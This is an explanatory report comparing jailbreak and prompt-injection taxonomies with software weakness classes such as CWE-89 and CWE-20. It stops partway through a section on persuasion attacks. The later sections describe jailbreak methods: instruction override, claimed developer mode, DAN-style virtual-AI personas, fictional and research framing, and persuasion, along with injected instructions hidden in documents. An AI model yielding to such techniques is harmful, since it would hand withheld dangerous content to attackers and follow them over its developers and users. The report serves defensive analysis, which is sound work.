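# Jailbreak families and attack taxonomies compared with software vulnerability classes

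## What are jailbreaks, and what are software weakness classes?

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model produce content that its safety training or safeguards are meant to prevent, such as instructions for building a weapon. Researchers and companies sort jailbreaks into named families, including role-play, encoding and many-shot prompting (filling a long prompt with examples of a model complying). Software security's main classification system, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), is older. It lists types of mistake in design, code or configuration that can leave a product open to attack. A flaw's CWE class helps engineers decide what to change and where else to look for the same mistake. It is unclear whether jailbreak families, which look like a similar kind of list, can guide fixes in the same way.

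Two failures show the difficulty. The first is SQL injection, which MITRE's catalogue entry *CWE-89* illustrates with a website where logged-in users search their own items by name. (SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases, and MITRE is the American non-profit organisation that runs the catalogue.) The program builds its command by joining fixed text, the user's account name and whatever the user typed, with quotation marks around the typed name. If an attacker types a quotation mark too, the database treats it as the end of the name and the rest of the typing as part of the command. The attacker can then add a condition that is always true, which makes the database return every owner's items. The mistake is in the line of code that joins the typed text to the command. The standard repair is a parameterised query, which passes the command and the typed text to the database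 separately, so that the text cannot act as a command.

In the second failure, a chat model refuses a dangerous request in plain English but answers the same request when the user rewrites it in a simple text encoding or a less common language. A developer looking for the cause has to examine the model's weights (billions of learned numbers), the data that shaped them, and any filters around the model, because there is no faulty line of code to find.

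### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, and nothing in that stage teaches it to refuse harmful requests. It learns to refuse them mostly in a later stage called safety training. Commonly, people or other models write and rank replies to harmful requests, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred replies more likely. This gives the model a tendency to refuse, which developers can measure on examples but cannot find written in the model as a rule.

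An application's developer usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It may set a topic, a tone and a list of things to decline. The system prompt and the user's message reach the model as one stream of text. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, a weakness entry about applications that build prompts from outside data, notes that a model often can't tell which instructions are malicious. Model developers train models to prioritize the system prompt, but this is a learned tendency.

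Many services also run a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for harmful content. MITRE lists such outside components, which it calls "supervisors" and "guardrails", among its possible mitigations. A classifier can block a harmful reply that the chat model would otherwise have given, but it can also miss one, for example because the harmful content is in a form that was rare in the classifier's training data.

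A jailbreak has to get past every layer present, so the harmful reply alone does not show which layer should have caught it and needs repair. In the encoding example, the safety training may have covered too few encoded requests, or the classifier may have failed to decode the text, or both.

A model also fails when it answers a harmful request that was asked plainly, but that isn't a jailbreak. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, a paper from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They use "safety evaluation" for tests with ordinary or barely adversarial prompts, and "jailbreak evaluation" for tests of how far a system's safety degrades when someone tries to break it.

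### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are different attacks, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In a typical jailbreak, the user is the attacker and bypasses the restrictions that the model's provider or the application's developer placed on harmful content. A prompt injection is input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of doing the task set by the application's developer or user.

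MITRE gives a harmless example of prompt injection. An application takes two CWE numbers from a visitor and asks a chatbot to explain the difference between them. After the second number, the visitor adds an instruction to write a pirate poem about parrots, and the chatbot explains the two weaknesses and then writes the poem. This isn't a jailbreak, because no provider forbids poems about parrots, but the visitor still made the chatbot do something outside the developer's task. The consequences can be more serious when the application can do more. If the chatbot's output goes to a code interpreter, for example, an attacker may be able to run code. An attacker can also inject instructions without using the application, by putting them in a web page or document that an assistant reads for an innocent user.

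MITRE suggests fixing the CWE-number application by checking that each input consists of the letters "CWE", a hyphen and digits. A general chatbot has no fixed input format to check for, because its users may legitimately type almost anything.

A single attack can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection, as when text hidden in a document gets an assistant to write something its provider prohibits. Sources also draw the boundary differently. Maple and colleagues treat jailbreaks as prompt injections in which the attacker evades a safety policy. MITRE cautions that the root cause of a jailbreak might be a different weakness from the one in its prompt injection entry.

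### CVE, CWE and CAPEC

MITRE created three linked lists for software flaws, which Fasold calls a triad in *Know Your Weakest Link*. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), begun in 1999, records individual exploitable flaws in specific products. The same team started CWE in 2006 to sort the root causes of those flaws. Fasold reports that by CWE's fifteenth anniversary, CVE listed more than 165,000 vulnerabilities and CWE listed nearly 1,000 types of weakness. The third list, the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC), describes how attackers exploit weaknesses.

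A flaw in Drupal, a widely used program for running websites, shows how the lists serve different purposes. OSV's *CVE-2026-9082* (2026), a copy of the CVE record in an open vulnerability database, names the product, the affected versions and a severity of 9.8 out of 10, so an administrator can tell whether a site needs the update. Drupal's own advisory, reproduced in OSV's *DRUPAL-CORE-2026-004* (2026), places the flaw in the component that Drupal uses to make database queries safe. Specially crafted requests could get past that component on sites that use the PostgreSQL database. GCVE's *CVE-2026-9082* (2026), another copy of the record, includes an assessment by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, dated three days after publication, that attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

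The same record assigns the flaw to CWE-89, which covers any product that builds an SQL command from outside input without neutralising characters that could change the command's meaning. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that "could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities", and a vulnerability as an exploitable flaw that results from a weakness. CWE-89 is a "base" weakness, which means its description should be detailed enough for a reader to infer specific methods of detection and prevention. The glossary also discourages the word "insecure" in the names of weaknesses, because it does not indicate what error the developer made. This explains CWE-89's long official title, "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command". MITRE lists the familiar name, SQL injection, only as an alternative and labels it "attack-oriented".

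MITRE's *CAPEC-66* describes the same problem from the attacker's side. The attacker looks for places where the application accepts input, then tries characters with a special meaning in SQL to see which places react. From the error messages, the attacker guesses what the hidden command looks like, refines the input step by step, and finally uses it to read or change data. The entry's example is an older flaw in PHP-Nuke, another program for running websites. Its filter rejected known bad inputs, but attackers got past it by placing comment marks next to a forbidden keyword. A maintainer who knew the weakness, and not only this trick, would stop building commands out of typed text rather than just add the comment marks to the filter.

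Attacks and flaws also don't correspond one to one. MITRE recounts that in 2008, attackers compromised a large number of web servers with a single SQL injection string that worked against many different programs. These programs all had the same type of weakness, and each needed repair.

### A family name describes the attacker's method

A jailbreak family resembles a CAPEC entry much more than a CWE entry. "Role-play" means that the attacker asks the model to take on a character, and "encoding" means that the attacker disguises the text. The *LLM Jailbreak* entry in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the common strategies in the same way: overriding earlier instructions, switching the model's persona, wrapping a request in fiction, and escalating over several turns. These are all things an attacker does, rather than conditions in the model that a developer could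 remove.

CAPEC entries link attacks to the weaknesses they exploit, while jailbreak families do not. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* on CAPEC, an attack pattern describes how adversaries exploit "known weaknesses". The entry for SQL injection links to the CWE classes behind it, so a reader can trace the attack to the underlying mistake. Akaoma's *CAPEC-66 SQL Injection*, a third-party copy of the data, shows two classes: CWE-89 and a more general class for failing to check the syntax of input. The jailbreak entry doesn't link any of its strategies to a weakness. The copy in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, has an empty field for the digital objects that the attack touches.

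The family names are still useful. A tester who knows them can write new attacks of each kind, and some names suggest a possible cause. "Encoding", for example, suggests that a defence handles disguised text worse than plain text. "Role-play" says much less about the cause, since a model also has to play characters for many harmless reasons.

### Attack classes and hazard classes

Jailbreak tests also classify attempts by the kind of harm sought. Maple and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm, identified by its content or outcome, such as violent wrongdoing or a privacy violation. An attack is the strategy used to cause that harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a hazardous outcome with its severity. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, organises its results by hazard, with categories such as violent crimes, self-harm, hate and specialised advice. Attack and hazard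 classes are independent. For example, a tester can encode requests about privacy or violence, and can also use role-play to seek the same violent content.

A report that lists only hazards omits the attack method. If a model leaks private data under attack, the label "privacy" does not show whether the attacker used a persona or an encoding to get the request through, and those may call for different defences. MITRE's *CAPEC Glossary* makes a similar distinction. It counts a group of attacks as an attack pattern if they share a method, but only as a "category" if they share an effect or intent.

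For these reasons Maple and colleagues sort jailbreaks by "mechanism", meaning how a prompt manipulates the model, and they argue that this aligns a taxonomy with how mitigations are designed. They assume a tester who sees only inputs and outputs, with no access to weights, system prompts or classifiers. A taxonomy made under that assumption can separate encoded prompts from reordered ones, but it isn't based on direct observation of what went wrong inside the model.

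### What a red team can report

Red-teaming is attacking a system with its owner's consent to find failures before hostile users do. Red teams write prompts by hand and also use programs or other models to generate and refine them. They usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a grader, either a person or another model, judges to have produced the withheld content.

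The success rate depends on what the team counts as an attempt. Models can give different replies to the same prompt, so MITRE recommends running each test case several times, and again whenever the model or its weights change. A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of eventual success. If each attempt independently has a one in twenty chance of working, an attacker who tries twenty times has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

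How strong an attack appears also depends on the grader. Maple and colleagues describe a paired test, which scores a system on ordinary hazardous prompts and then on the same prompts rewritten as attacks, so that the drop in safety can be attributed to the attack. They withheld comparative results because they had not yet analysed how reliable their graders were on each kind of attack. A grader that misjudges encoded replies, for example, could make encoding attacks look weaker or stronger than they are.

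Suppose a red team gets one encoded request past a model and files it under "encoding". The developer could add encoded requests to the safety training, decode every input before the classifier sees it, or block all encoded text, including harmless uses. The label is consistent with all three repairs, so it doesn't show which one is needed. It may even cover several unrelated faults. CWE's editors call such an entry a "loose composite", meaning that the public thinks of it as one weakness when it is really a list of several. MITRE's example is "insecure temporary file".

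## How do weakness classes guide fixes in software?

A class that covers several unrelated faults gives an engineer no starting point for a repair. CWE's editors therefore arrange entries in levels, from very general to very specific, and advise people which levels to use when recording the cause of a flaw.

The list began as an aid for tools that check code. *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration*, an early proposal for it, aimed to extend the idea behind CVE to products and services that look for security flaws in software. Such a tool may check a program in which nobody has yet found a flaw, so it needs descriptions of types of mistake rather than a record of past flaws in named products.

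SQL injection entered CWE, then still a draft, in July 2006 as "SQL Injection". MITRE renamed the entry six times between April 2008 and June 2010. One discarded title was "Failure to Sanitize Data into SQL Queries", and a later one was "Failure to Preserve SQL Query Structure". The earlier title suggests fixing the flaw by cleaning the typed text, while the later one suggests keeping that text out of the command, which is closer to what a parameterised query does.

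### Pillars, classes, bases and variants

CWE sorts its weaknesses into four levels. MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance* distinguishes the levels by how many "dimensions" an entry describes, such as the behaviour that goes wrong, the resource involved, the programming language and the technology. The ten pillars are the most general, and each describes one or two dimensions in abstract terms. A class usually describes two and doesn't depend on a particular language or technology. A base describes two or three. A variant is the narrowest level and usually concerns one type of product.

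The entries around SQL injection show what each level adds. The class CWE-943 covers programs that fail to neutralise special characters in a data query, in any query language. The base entry below it, CWE-89, covers only SQL. The variant below that, CWE-564, covers SQL injection in programs that use Hibernate, a library through which Java programs store data. An engineer who is given CWE-943 knows that outside text can change a query. With CWE-89, the engineer also knows which commands to inspect and the usual repair, and with CWE-564, which library's calls to check.

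For this reason, MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* recommends base and variant entries whenever possible. Analysts may use a class if no accurate base or variant exists. They should never use a category, which only groups similar weaknesses for browsing. Each entry also has a usage label, from "allowed" to "prohibited", showing whether analysts can assign it to a real flaw. MITRE also warns against forcing a flaw into a narrow entry that doesn't fit.

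Analysts also have to separate a flaw's cause from its circumstances. MITRE's example is a one-sentence report in which an "insecure direct object reference" lets an unauthenticated attacker read data and run commands with full administrator rights. Only the insecure reference is a weakness. The program lets people reach an item by naming it, without checking whether they are allowed to. "Unauthenticated attacker" describes who can exploit the flaw, and "full administrator rights" describes what they gain. An analyst who mistook either phrase for the cause could send the repair team to the login system, which is not at fault.

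### Tracing one bug report to its cause

People can report a flaw without mentioning an attack. One of MITRE's examples for CWE-89 is a program that stores a surname typed by a user. Suppose a customer named O'Reilly tells the program's support desk that she gets an error whenever she tries to save her name.

The programmer anticipated bad input and meant the code to accept only letters, hyphens and apostrophes, which all occur in real surnames. The code then places the name between quotation marks inside an SQL command. As in the earlier example, the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark. It then tries to parse "Reilly" as part of the command, and the customer gets an error. An attacker could also exploit the permitted hyphens, because many databases ignore the rest of a line after two hyphens in a row.

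Deleting apostrophes is the quickest way to stop the error, but the program then records the wrong name. Rejecting hyphens would exclude customers with hyphenated names. The programmer could also escape each apostrophe by adding a marker before it so that the database treats it as text. MITRE considers manual escaping helpful but not sufficient, since attackers can look for fields without quotation marks or for attacks that don't need the escaped characters.

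With all these repairs, the program still joins a name to a command. A parameterised query avoids this. The program first sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the command's structure. The program then supplies the name as a value for the placeholder. An apostrophe in the name can no longer change the command's structure, so O'Reilly can save her name, and an attacker's text is simply stored as a surname.

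The remedy works only if the user's text stays separate from the command all the way to the database. Some teams move their SQL into stored procedures, which are small programs kept in the database. MITRE gives an example of one that receives the user's text properly but then joins it to a command, which recreates the flaw inside the procedure.

The same SQL injection flaw can cause different damage on different databases. On a server that accepts several commands at once, such as Microsoft SQL Server 2000, an attacker can end the intended command and add another that deletes a table. Oracle's database rejects that attack, though attackers may still be able to read data they shouldn't see. Sorting these incidents by effect would separate data theft from data destruction, even though the same line of code could allow both.

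### Searching for variants and banning the interface

A programmer who joined text to a command in one place has probably done it elsewhere, so finding one flaw is a reason to look for others like it. This search is called variant analysis, and it is older than CWE. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) describes a method from the early 1970s in which testers studied a system, guessed where it might have flaws, and checked each guess. They then generalised from the confirmed flaws to decide where to look next.

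Static analysis automates much of this search by examining code without running it. For SQL injection, a tool can mark every place where outside data enters the program and every call that sends a command to the database. It then follows the data between them and reports any path on which the data becomes part of a command's text. This is better than testing only the obvious form fields because, in MITRE's list of real cases, malicious text entered different products through a group name, a security certificate, a web request header or a message to an AI chatbot. A tool that follows data to the database can look for all of these attacks in the same way.

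A tool that searches for this weakness may raise a false alarm because it fails to recognise that the program already checks a value properly. It may also miss a flaw if a library builds the SQL command and the library's code isn't available. MITRE states that full accuracy and coverage aren't feasible. Testers can add dynamic analysis, which runs the program on large numbers of varied inputs, but MITRE rates it as only moderately effective for this weakness.

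A team can also stop programmers from adding new instances. MITRE's first suggested mitigation is a well-checked library that prevents the weakness or at least makes it easier to avoid. The team might write a database library that accepts only commands fixed in the source code, with outside values passed separately, and set its build system to reject any code that calls the database without going through the library. A programmer who tries to join text to a command then gets an error before the program ships. The team would still need a short list of reviewed exceptions, because some programs have to build queries as they run.

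This arrangement makes the shared library very important. The Drupal flaw from the previous section was in such a component, so one mistake exposed many sites whose own code may have been sound, but the maintainers could fix it in one place.

Other measures limit the damage without fixing the cause. A firewall can block requests that look like SQL injection, and MITRE recommends one as an emergency measure or where a third party controls the code. But attackers may be able to disguise their requests, and the firewall may block legitimate ones. Restricting the program's database permissions also helps, since an account that can't delete tables is less useful to an attacker.

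### Memory safety in Android

Memory-safety errors are a broader class than SQL injection, and preventing them takes much more work. In languages such as C and C++, a program can write past the end of the memory set aside for some data, or use memory it has already given up. Attackers can sometimes exploit these mistakes to run their own code. Memory-safe languages, including Java, Kotlin and Rust, prevent most of these mistakes by checking the program before or while it runs.

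Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reports that the yearly number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) counts 27 up to September 2024, which the company extrapolated to 36 for the whole year. From 2019 to 2024, memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that this share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025.

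Google says the main cause was its decision, around 2019, to write new code in memory-safe languages. It left most of the old code as it was, apart from bug fixes. This worked quickly even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, because vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code, and people find and remove them as the code ages.

Google models vulnerability lifetimes as exponentially distributed. If the average lifetime is λ years, the share of the original vulnerabilities still present after t years is e^(−t/λ). Google's simulation uses an average of 2.5 years, so five-year-old code retains e^(−2), or about 14 per cent, of its original vulnerabilities. Its vulnerability density is therefore 7.4 times lower than that of new code, the figure Google gives for Android and its browser project Chromium. With the longer lifetimes from a study of open-source software,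 the density is 3.4 times lower. In both cases, a team that stops adding unsafe code can expect the number of memory-safety flaws to fall without rewriting its existing code. In the simulation, the number fell even while the amount of unsafe code was still growing slightly.

The figures don't prove that the change of language caused the whole fall. Google cautioned in 2022 that correlation isn't necessarily causation, and added in 2024 that parallel work on the safety of its older code may have contributed. The share could also have fallen only because other types of flaw became more common. But the yearly count fell too, apart from a slight rise in 2023, and the timing fits the model's prediction.

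Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical density of about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The exact ratio is uncertain because the Rust estimate is based on a single bug and researchers have had less time to examine that code. But the Rust code would need about 5,000 such bugs to match the older density.

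The one potential vulnerability was in "unsafe" Rust, which is code in specially marked blocks where the compiler relaxes some of its checks. Vander Stoep says a complete ban on unsafe code isn't workable because an operating system has to control hardware and work with code in other languages. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in such blocks, and reviewers know to give it extra scrutiny. Google found the bug before release, and Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, would have made it impossible to exploit.

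Old code still causes security problems. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that the most severe flaw in Android's November 2026 security bulletin is a memory-safety mistake in a C++ file that creates preview images. The file's copyright notice dates from 2017, although it is unclear when the flaw was introduced.

Google contrasts this approach with the industry's earlier ones. Companies at first patched flaws one by one as people reported them. They later added defences that made memory flaws harder to exploit, but these slowed programs down and started an arms race with attackers. Then they invested in automated testing to find flaws before attackers did, but researchers kept finding vulnerabilities in heavily tested code. Google says such testing treats symptoms, because programmers can still make the same mistakes afterwards.

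### Where CWE labels go wrong

CWE-20, "Improper Input Validation", shows how a class can fail to guide a fix. MITRE lists it at class level and discourages analysts from assigning it to real flaws, partly because people use it for poorly described flaws when a more specific entry would fit. They also often choose it when the program checked its input adequately but then transformed it incorrectly, which is another reason MITRE discourages its use.

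In the surname program, for example, the fault is in what the program does with the name after accepting it. An analyst could reasonably look at the O'Reilly report and choose CWE-20, since the trouble began with an unusual character in the input. That label would lead the programmer to tighten the validation, even though the apostrophe is a valid part of the name and the code should accept it.

Even where missing validation is the cause, an engineer who learns only that a product has improper input validation doesn't know which input to check or what to check it for. MITRE's advice on validation mentions length, type, range of values, missing or extra fields, syntax, consistency between fields, and business rules. For example, if a field should contain a colour, the word "boat" is wrong even though its characters are acceptable.

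Entries also overlap. An SQL injection flaw in a program that uses Hibernate fits both CWE-89 and CWE-564. In another of MITRE's examples, a website looks up a message by a value stored in the visitor's browser without checking that the value is a number. MITRE's fix is to convert the value to an integer, which is a form of validation, so an analyst could label the flaw CWE-20 or CWE-89. Weaknesses can also form chains in which one mistake leads to another, and two analysts may reasonably choose different links in the same chain.

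It's hard to say how often this happens, because MITRE's guidance gives no error rate and no measure of how often organisations disagree. MITRE does acknowledge that analysts don't map root causes "accurately at scale". It advises them to check each label with a colleague with slightly different skills and experience, which suggests that the choice depends partly on who makes it. MITRE (2024) announced a working group on the problem, whose founding members include Intel, Microsoft, Red Hat and CISA.

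Labeling has improved somewhat since. In Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns* (2026), MITRE's CWE lead reports that the data behind the 2025 list of the most dangerous weaknesses contain fewer very abstract labels and more at the more specific base and variant levels. The quality still varies, and a more specific label can still be wrong, so this trend alone doesn't show that analysts agree more often.

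Analysts also have more vulnerabilities to classify. Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,477 in July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Analysts who have less time for each record may be more likely to choose a broad label that is hard to dispute.

### Earlier criticism of vulnerability taxonomies

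Researchers noticed these difficulties well before CWE existed. In the 1970s, the Protection Analysis project at the University of Southern California collected more than 100 errors from six operating systems. Its members hoped to turn them into abstract patterns that would let people without security expertise find similar errors. They first proposed ten categories and later reorganised them into four. *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, a later taxonomy of coding errors, says the project failed partly because its procedure for turning errors into patterns wasn't comprehensive. It also notes that the technique could not be properly automated.

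In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, Bishop and Bailey (1996) used two security flaws to show that the Protection Analysis scheme and two others each allowed a flaw to be classified in more than one way. They considered this a basic defect because they thought a taxonomy should identify each item uniquely, as biologists aim to do with species. They wanted a taxonomy to help designers anticipate flaws, help people detect them, show what related flaws have in common so that developers can eliminate them, and let monitoring systems detect attempts to exploit them. If two people can classify the same flaw differently, counts of each class become unreliable, and so do decisions about which class to tackle first.

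Landwehr and colleagues classified each software flaw by how it entered a system, when it entered, and where it is. They accepted that mutually exclusive categories are often not feasible, especially at the finer levels, and tried to include a category only where it might help someone find or prevent flaws. They also argued that a taxonomy is never neutral, because it "implicitly embodies a theory" of the things it sorts.

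Each of these questions affects the choice of remedy. Code review may catch accidental flaws, but it is less likely to catch flaws that a malicious programmer has hidden. A search for coding errors would miss a bad design that a programmer implemented correctly. Of the 50 flaws that Landwehr and colleagues documented, 22 entered during requirements, specification or design, and 15 entered in the source code, though they warn that the 50 aren't a representative sample.

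Whether something is a flaw can depend on the system's purpose. Letting users install their own programs is a flaw in an air traffic control system but a normal feature of a personal computer, which would be much less useful without it.

Bishop (1999), in *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, proposed reducing the ambiguity by breaking each vulnerability down into "primitive conditions" that must hold for it to exist. He hypothesised that preventing such a condition also prevents undiscovered vulnerabilities. Parameterised queries, for example, remove the condition that outside text can become part of a command, so the programmer doesn't need to know which attacks would have exploited it.

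Some security taxonomies are not meant to guide repairs. *Bug Taxonomies*, a survey of classification schemes for software testers, describes John Howard's doctoral work, which aimed to classify attacks on the internet and analyse the records of them. Howard studied incidents reported between 1989 and 1995 to CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to attacks. Such a scheme can show which attacks are common without identifying the mistakes that let them succeed.

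### Five tests for a class that guides fixes

None of these works provides a ready-made way to compare software classes with jailbreak families. The five tests below are this report's own, drawn from the criteria and cases above.

1. Agreement on membership: people who work separately from the same information put the same cases in the class. This follows Bishop and Bailey, but it allows a case to belong to two classes as long as people agree that it does.
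2. A common cause: the members share a mistake or condition, and not only an attack method or an effect.
3. A locatable cause: an engineer can find the cause in a particular system, whether it is in a line of code, a component, a setting or a design decision.
4. A class-wide remedy: one type of change removes the cause from all members, including those that nobody has found.
5. A way to verify the remedy: an engineer can check that the change is in place and effective without waiting for the next attack.

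The table applies them to SQL injection and improper input validation.

| Test | SQL injection (CWE-89) | Improper input validation (CWE-20) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on membership | Mostly passes. Analysts can see in the code whether outside text becomes part of an SQL command, but neighbouring entries overlap. | Fails. Analysts use it for vague reports and for flaws with other causes. |
| Common cause | Passes. The program lets data act as part of a command. | Fails. The missing check may concern length, type, meaning or something else. |
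| Locatable cause | Passes. The cause is where the program builds the command. | Partly passes. Each missing check belongs somewhere in the code, but the class gives little help in finding it. |
| Class-wide remedy | Passes, with exceptions for queries that a program has to build as it runs. | Fails. "Validate the input" means something different for each field. |
| Verification | Mostly passes. Static analysis and build rules can check most code, but not all of it. | Partly passes. Engineers can test one check at a time, once they know what it should accept. |

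The scores are judgements. The score for agreement on CWE-89 is the least certain because it is based on the clarity of the definition rather than a measured rate of agreement between analysts.

The tests also assess only whether a class can guide a fix, not whether anyone applies it. SQL injection is still on MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous weaknesses. One public database that reproduces MITRE's entry links it to 28,436 vulnerability records, although some flaws may appear there more than once. Programmers have had a reliable remedy for years, but each team has to adopt it, and many programming interfaces still accept commands built by joining text.

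## What are the main families of jailbreak, and how does each work?

Analysts classify a flaw as CWE-89 based on one feature of the code, which is that outside text becomes part of an SQL command. Jailbreak families are based on different kinds of features. Names such as "role-play" and "encoding" describe the text of a prompt, while "multi-turn" describes how the attacker delivers it and "optimised" describes how the attacker found it. If a program searches for an effective role-play prompt and an attacker sends the result in stages over a conversation, the attack belongs to the role-play, optimised and multi-turn families.

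Some recent surveys separate these features. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) classifies prompt injections by "construction", meaning how the attacker builds the text around the request, and records the delivery, goal and search method separately. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a common label for security survey papers, including several cited below.) It lists six things an attacker can change: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a filter can read it, the reason to comply, the situation, and the form of the response. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division for jailbreaks. It distinguishes the "search strategy", which is how an attacker generates and selects prompts, from the "carrier strategy", which is how a prompt packages the harmful request. The two are independent, because a program can search for any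 kind of packaging.

Of the families below, only multi-turn escalation and automatically optimised text are not about the wording or layout of the prompt.

### Instruction override

In an instruction override, the attacker tells the model that its earlier rules no longer apply, and usually states the harmful request plainly. The wording varies, but the attacker always makes a claim about which instructions the model should follow. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025), a taxonomy that collects earlier names for each technique, calls this "context ignoring" and links the wider group to "goal hijacking", a term Perez and Ribeiro used in 2022.

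The usual explanation for why overrides work is that a model has only a learned tendency to rank the system prompt above the user's message. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies, describes this weakness as overreliance on user instructions. The explanation accounts well for overrides that cancel a developer's system prompt, but less well for those that defeat safety training, because the tendency to refuse is in the model's weights and an attacker can't cancel it like an instruction. Those overrides may work by making the request look authorised.

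Claims of special access are a borderline case. Some attackers tell the model that it is in developer mode or has already been jailbroken. Giarrusso and colleagues put these claims in a separate family called "privilege escalation", along with requests typed in capital letters to look like commands. In software security, privilege escalation means gaining permissions that the system should have denied. The jailbreak version usually involves no real permissions, so there is no faulty permission check to repair.

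An attacker can also format text to look like a message from the developer. Damianakis and Psounis treat this as a separate class because it changes the apparent source of the instruction. They count an override as a prompt injection only if an application or user has given the model an instruction to override. The same text sent to a model with no system prompt can still be a jailbreak.

### Role-play and persona

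Role-play prompts ask the model to answer as somebody or something else, such as a criminal, a fictional expert or an AI without restrictions. The character, setting and tone vary, but the speaker is always one who would plausibly give the answer that the usual assistant withholds.

Training on stories, scripts and conversations teaches models to continue text in the voice of a described speaker. Developers also want models to play characters, because users ask for language tutors, game characters and practice interviewers. When a prompt describes a speaker who would answer a harmful question, staying in character conflicts with refusing. Giarrusso and colleagues suggest that models associate certain roles with unmoderated behaviour. Hong and colleagues similarly say that character prompts lead a model to suspend its safety judgements within the fiction. Both explanations are plausible, but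 Hong and colleagues caution that their labels don't establish causes.

Earlier researchers called the family "pretending", "cognitive hacking" or "virtualisation", among other names. Its best-known members are the DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts, which ask the model to act as an AI that has no rules. People shared these prompts online, and Shen and colleagues studied them in 2024. Maple and colleagues warn in their methodology paper that widely publicised role-play and persona prompts dominate informal attack collections. The number of such prompts in a collection is therefore a poor guide to how much of the problem they represent.

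The main classifications don't treat role-play and persona as two families. MITRE lists "roleplay / persona switching" as one strategy, Hong and colleagues describe one weakness that covers both, and Giarrusso and colleagues place personas inside role-play. On this evidence, a persona is better understood as a component of most role-play prompts than as a separate family. The terms still differ slightly in ordinary language, since a persona is an identity and role-play is an activity. A user can ask the model to answer as a retired locksmith without setting any scene, or stage a scene in which the model voices two characters and has no single persona.

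Giarrusso and colleagues borrow a division that may be more useful from Yu and colleagues (2024), between "defined personas" and "virtual AI". A defined persona is a particular character. A virtual AI is an imaginary model with superior abilities, opposite values or an alternate mode. Unlike the locksmith prompt, a DAN prompt states that the model's rules don't apply, which makes it an instruction override as well. A developer could perhaps train a model to disregard such claims without making it worse at playing characters.

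Role-play as a virtual AI seems to be common. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, and annotated the 1,364 conversations. Role-play was the most frequent technique in combined attacks, and 240 of its 331 occurrences used a virtual AI. Much of what a red team labels as role-play may therefore be close to instruction override, though the proportion could differ for other attackers and models.

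It can also be unclear whose role a prompt describes. One of MITRE's examples of persona switching is the phrase "as a security researcher", which could refer to the model or the user. If it refers to the user, it is a claimed credential, which is closer to persuasion. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, puts roles for the model and the user in the same class. The "grandma" exploit, in which the model speaks as the user's grandmother, combines a persona with an emotional appeal, so it fits both the persona and persuasion families.

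### Fictional and hypothetical framing

An attacker can also ask for the withheld content as part of a story, a joke, a thought experiment or an account of the past. Whatever the form, a reader could extract the harmful content and use it. Hong and colleagues explain that the scenario misleads the model about the user's purpose. Purpose matters because many acceptable requests resemble harmful ones. For example, a novelist may need a convincing poisoning scene but not instructions that work.

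Fictional framing is close enough to role-play that Giarrusso and colleagues put both under "impersonation attacks and fictional scenarios". Role-play changes who is speaking, while fictional framing changes what the text is supposed to be. A model can write a story as its author without adopting a character. If a character in the story explains the harmful procedure, the prompt uses both methods.

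A user may also give a request a nonfictional frame, such as academic research or a controlled experiment, which Giarrusso and colleagues call "benign context framing". In their exercise, this was the only technique that appeared in a successful attack on each of the nine tasks, which ranged from eliciting bias to revealing a hidden word. MITRE describes a related strategy of asking for analysis, templates or edge cases that would contain the forbidden material implicitly.

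Graders also have to decide when a story is harmful. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) scores each reply on whether it legitimises the harm and whether it enables it. Its standard has exemptions for narratives, but not for child sexual exploitation. The results exclude the "content framing and deception" attack because of a limitation in the automated evaluator, so they don't show how well this closely related category works.

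### Persuasion

Persuasion leaves the request visible and adds reasons to comply, such as fabricated statistics, an expert's supposed approval, flattery, an emergency or a threat. Zeng and colleagues (2024) identified forty techniques and grouped them into thirteen strategies, which Giarrusso and colleagues condense into six categories. They attribute the attacks' success to patterns of social influence and negotiation that models learn from human dialogue.

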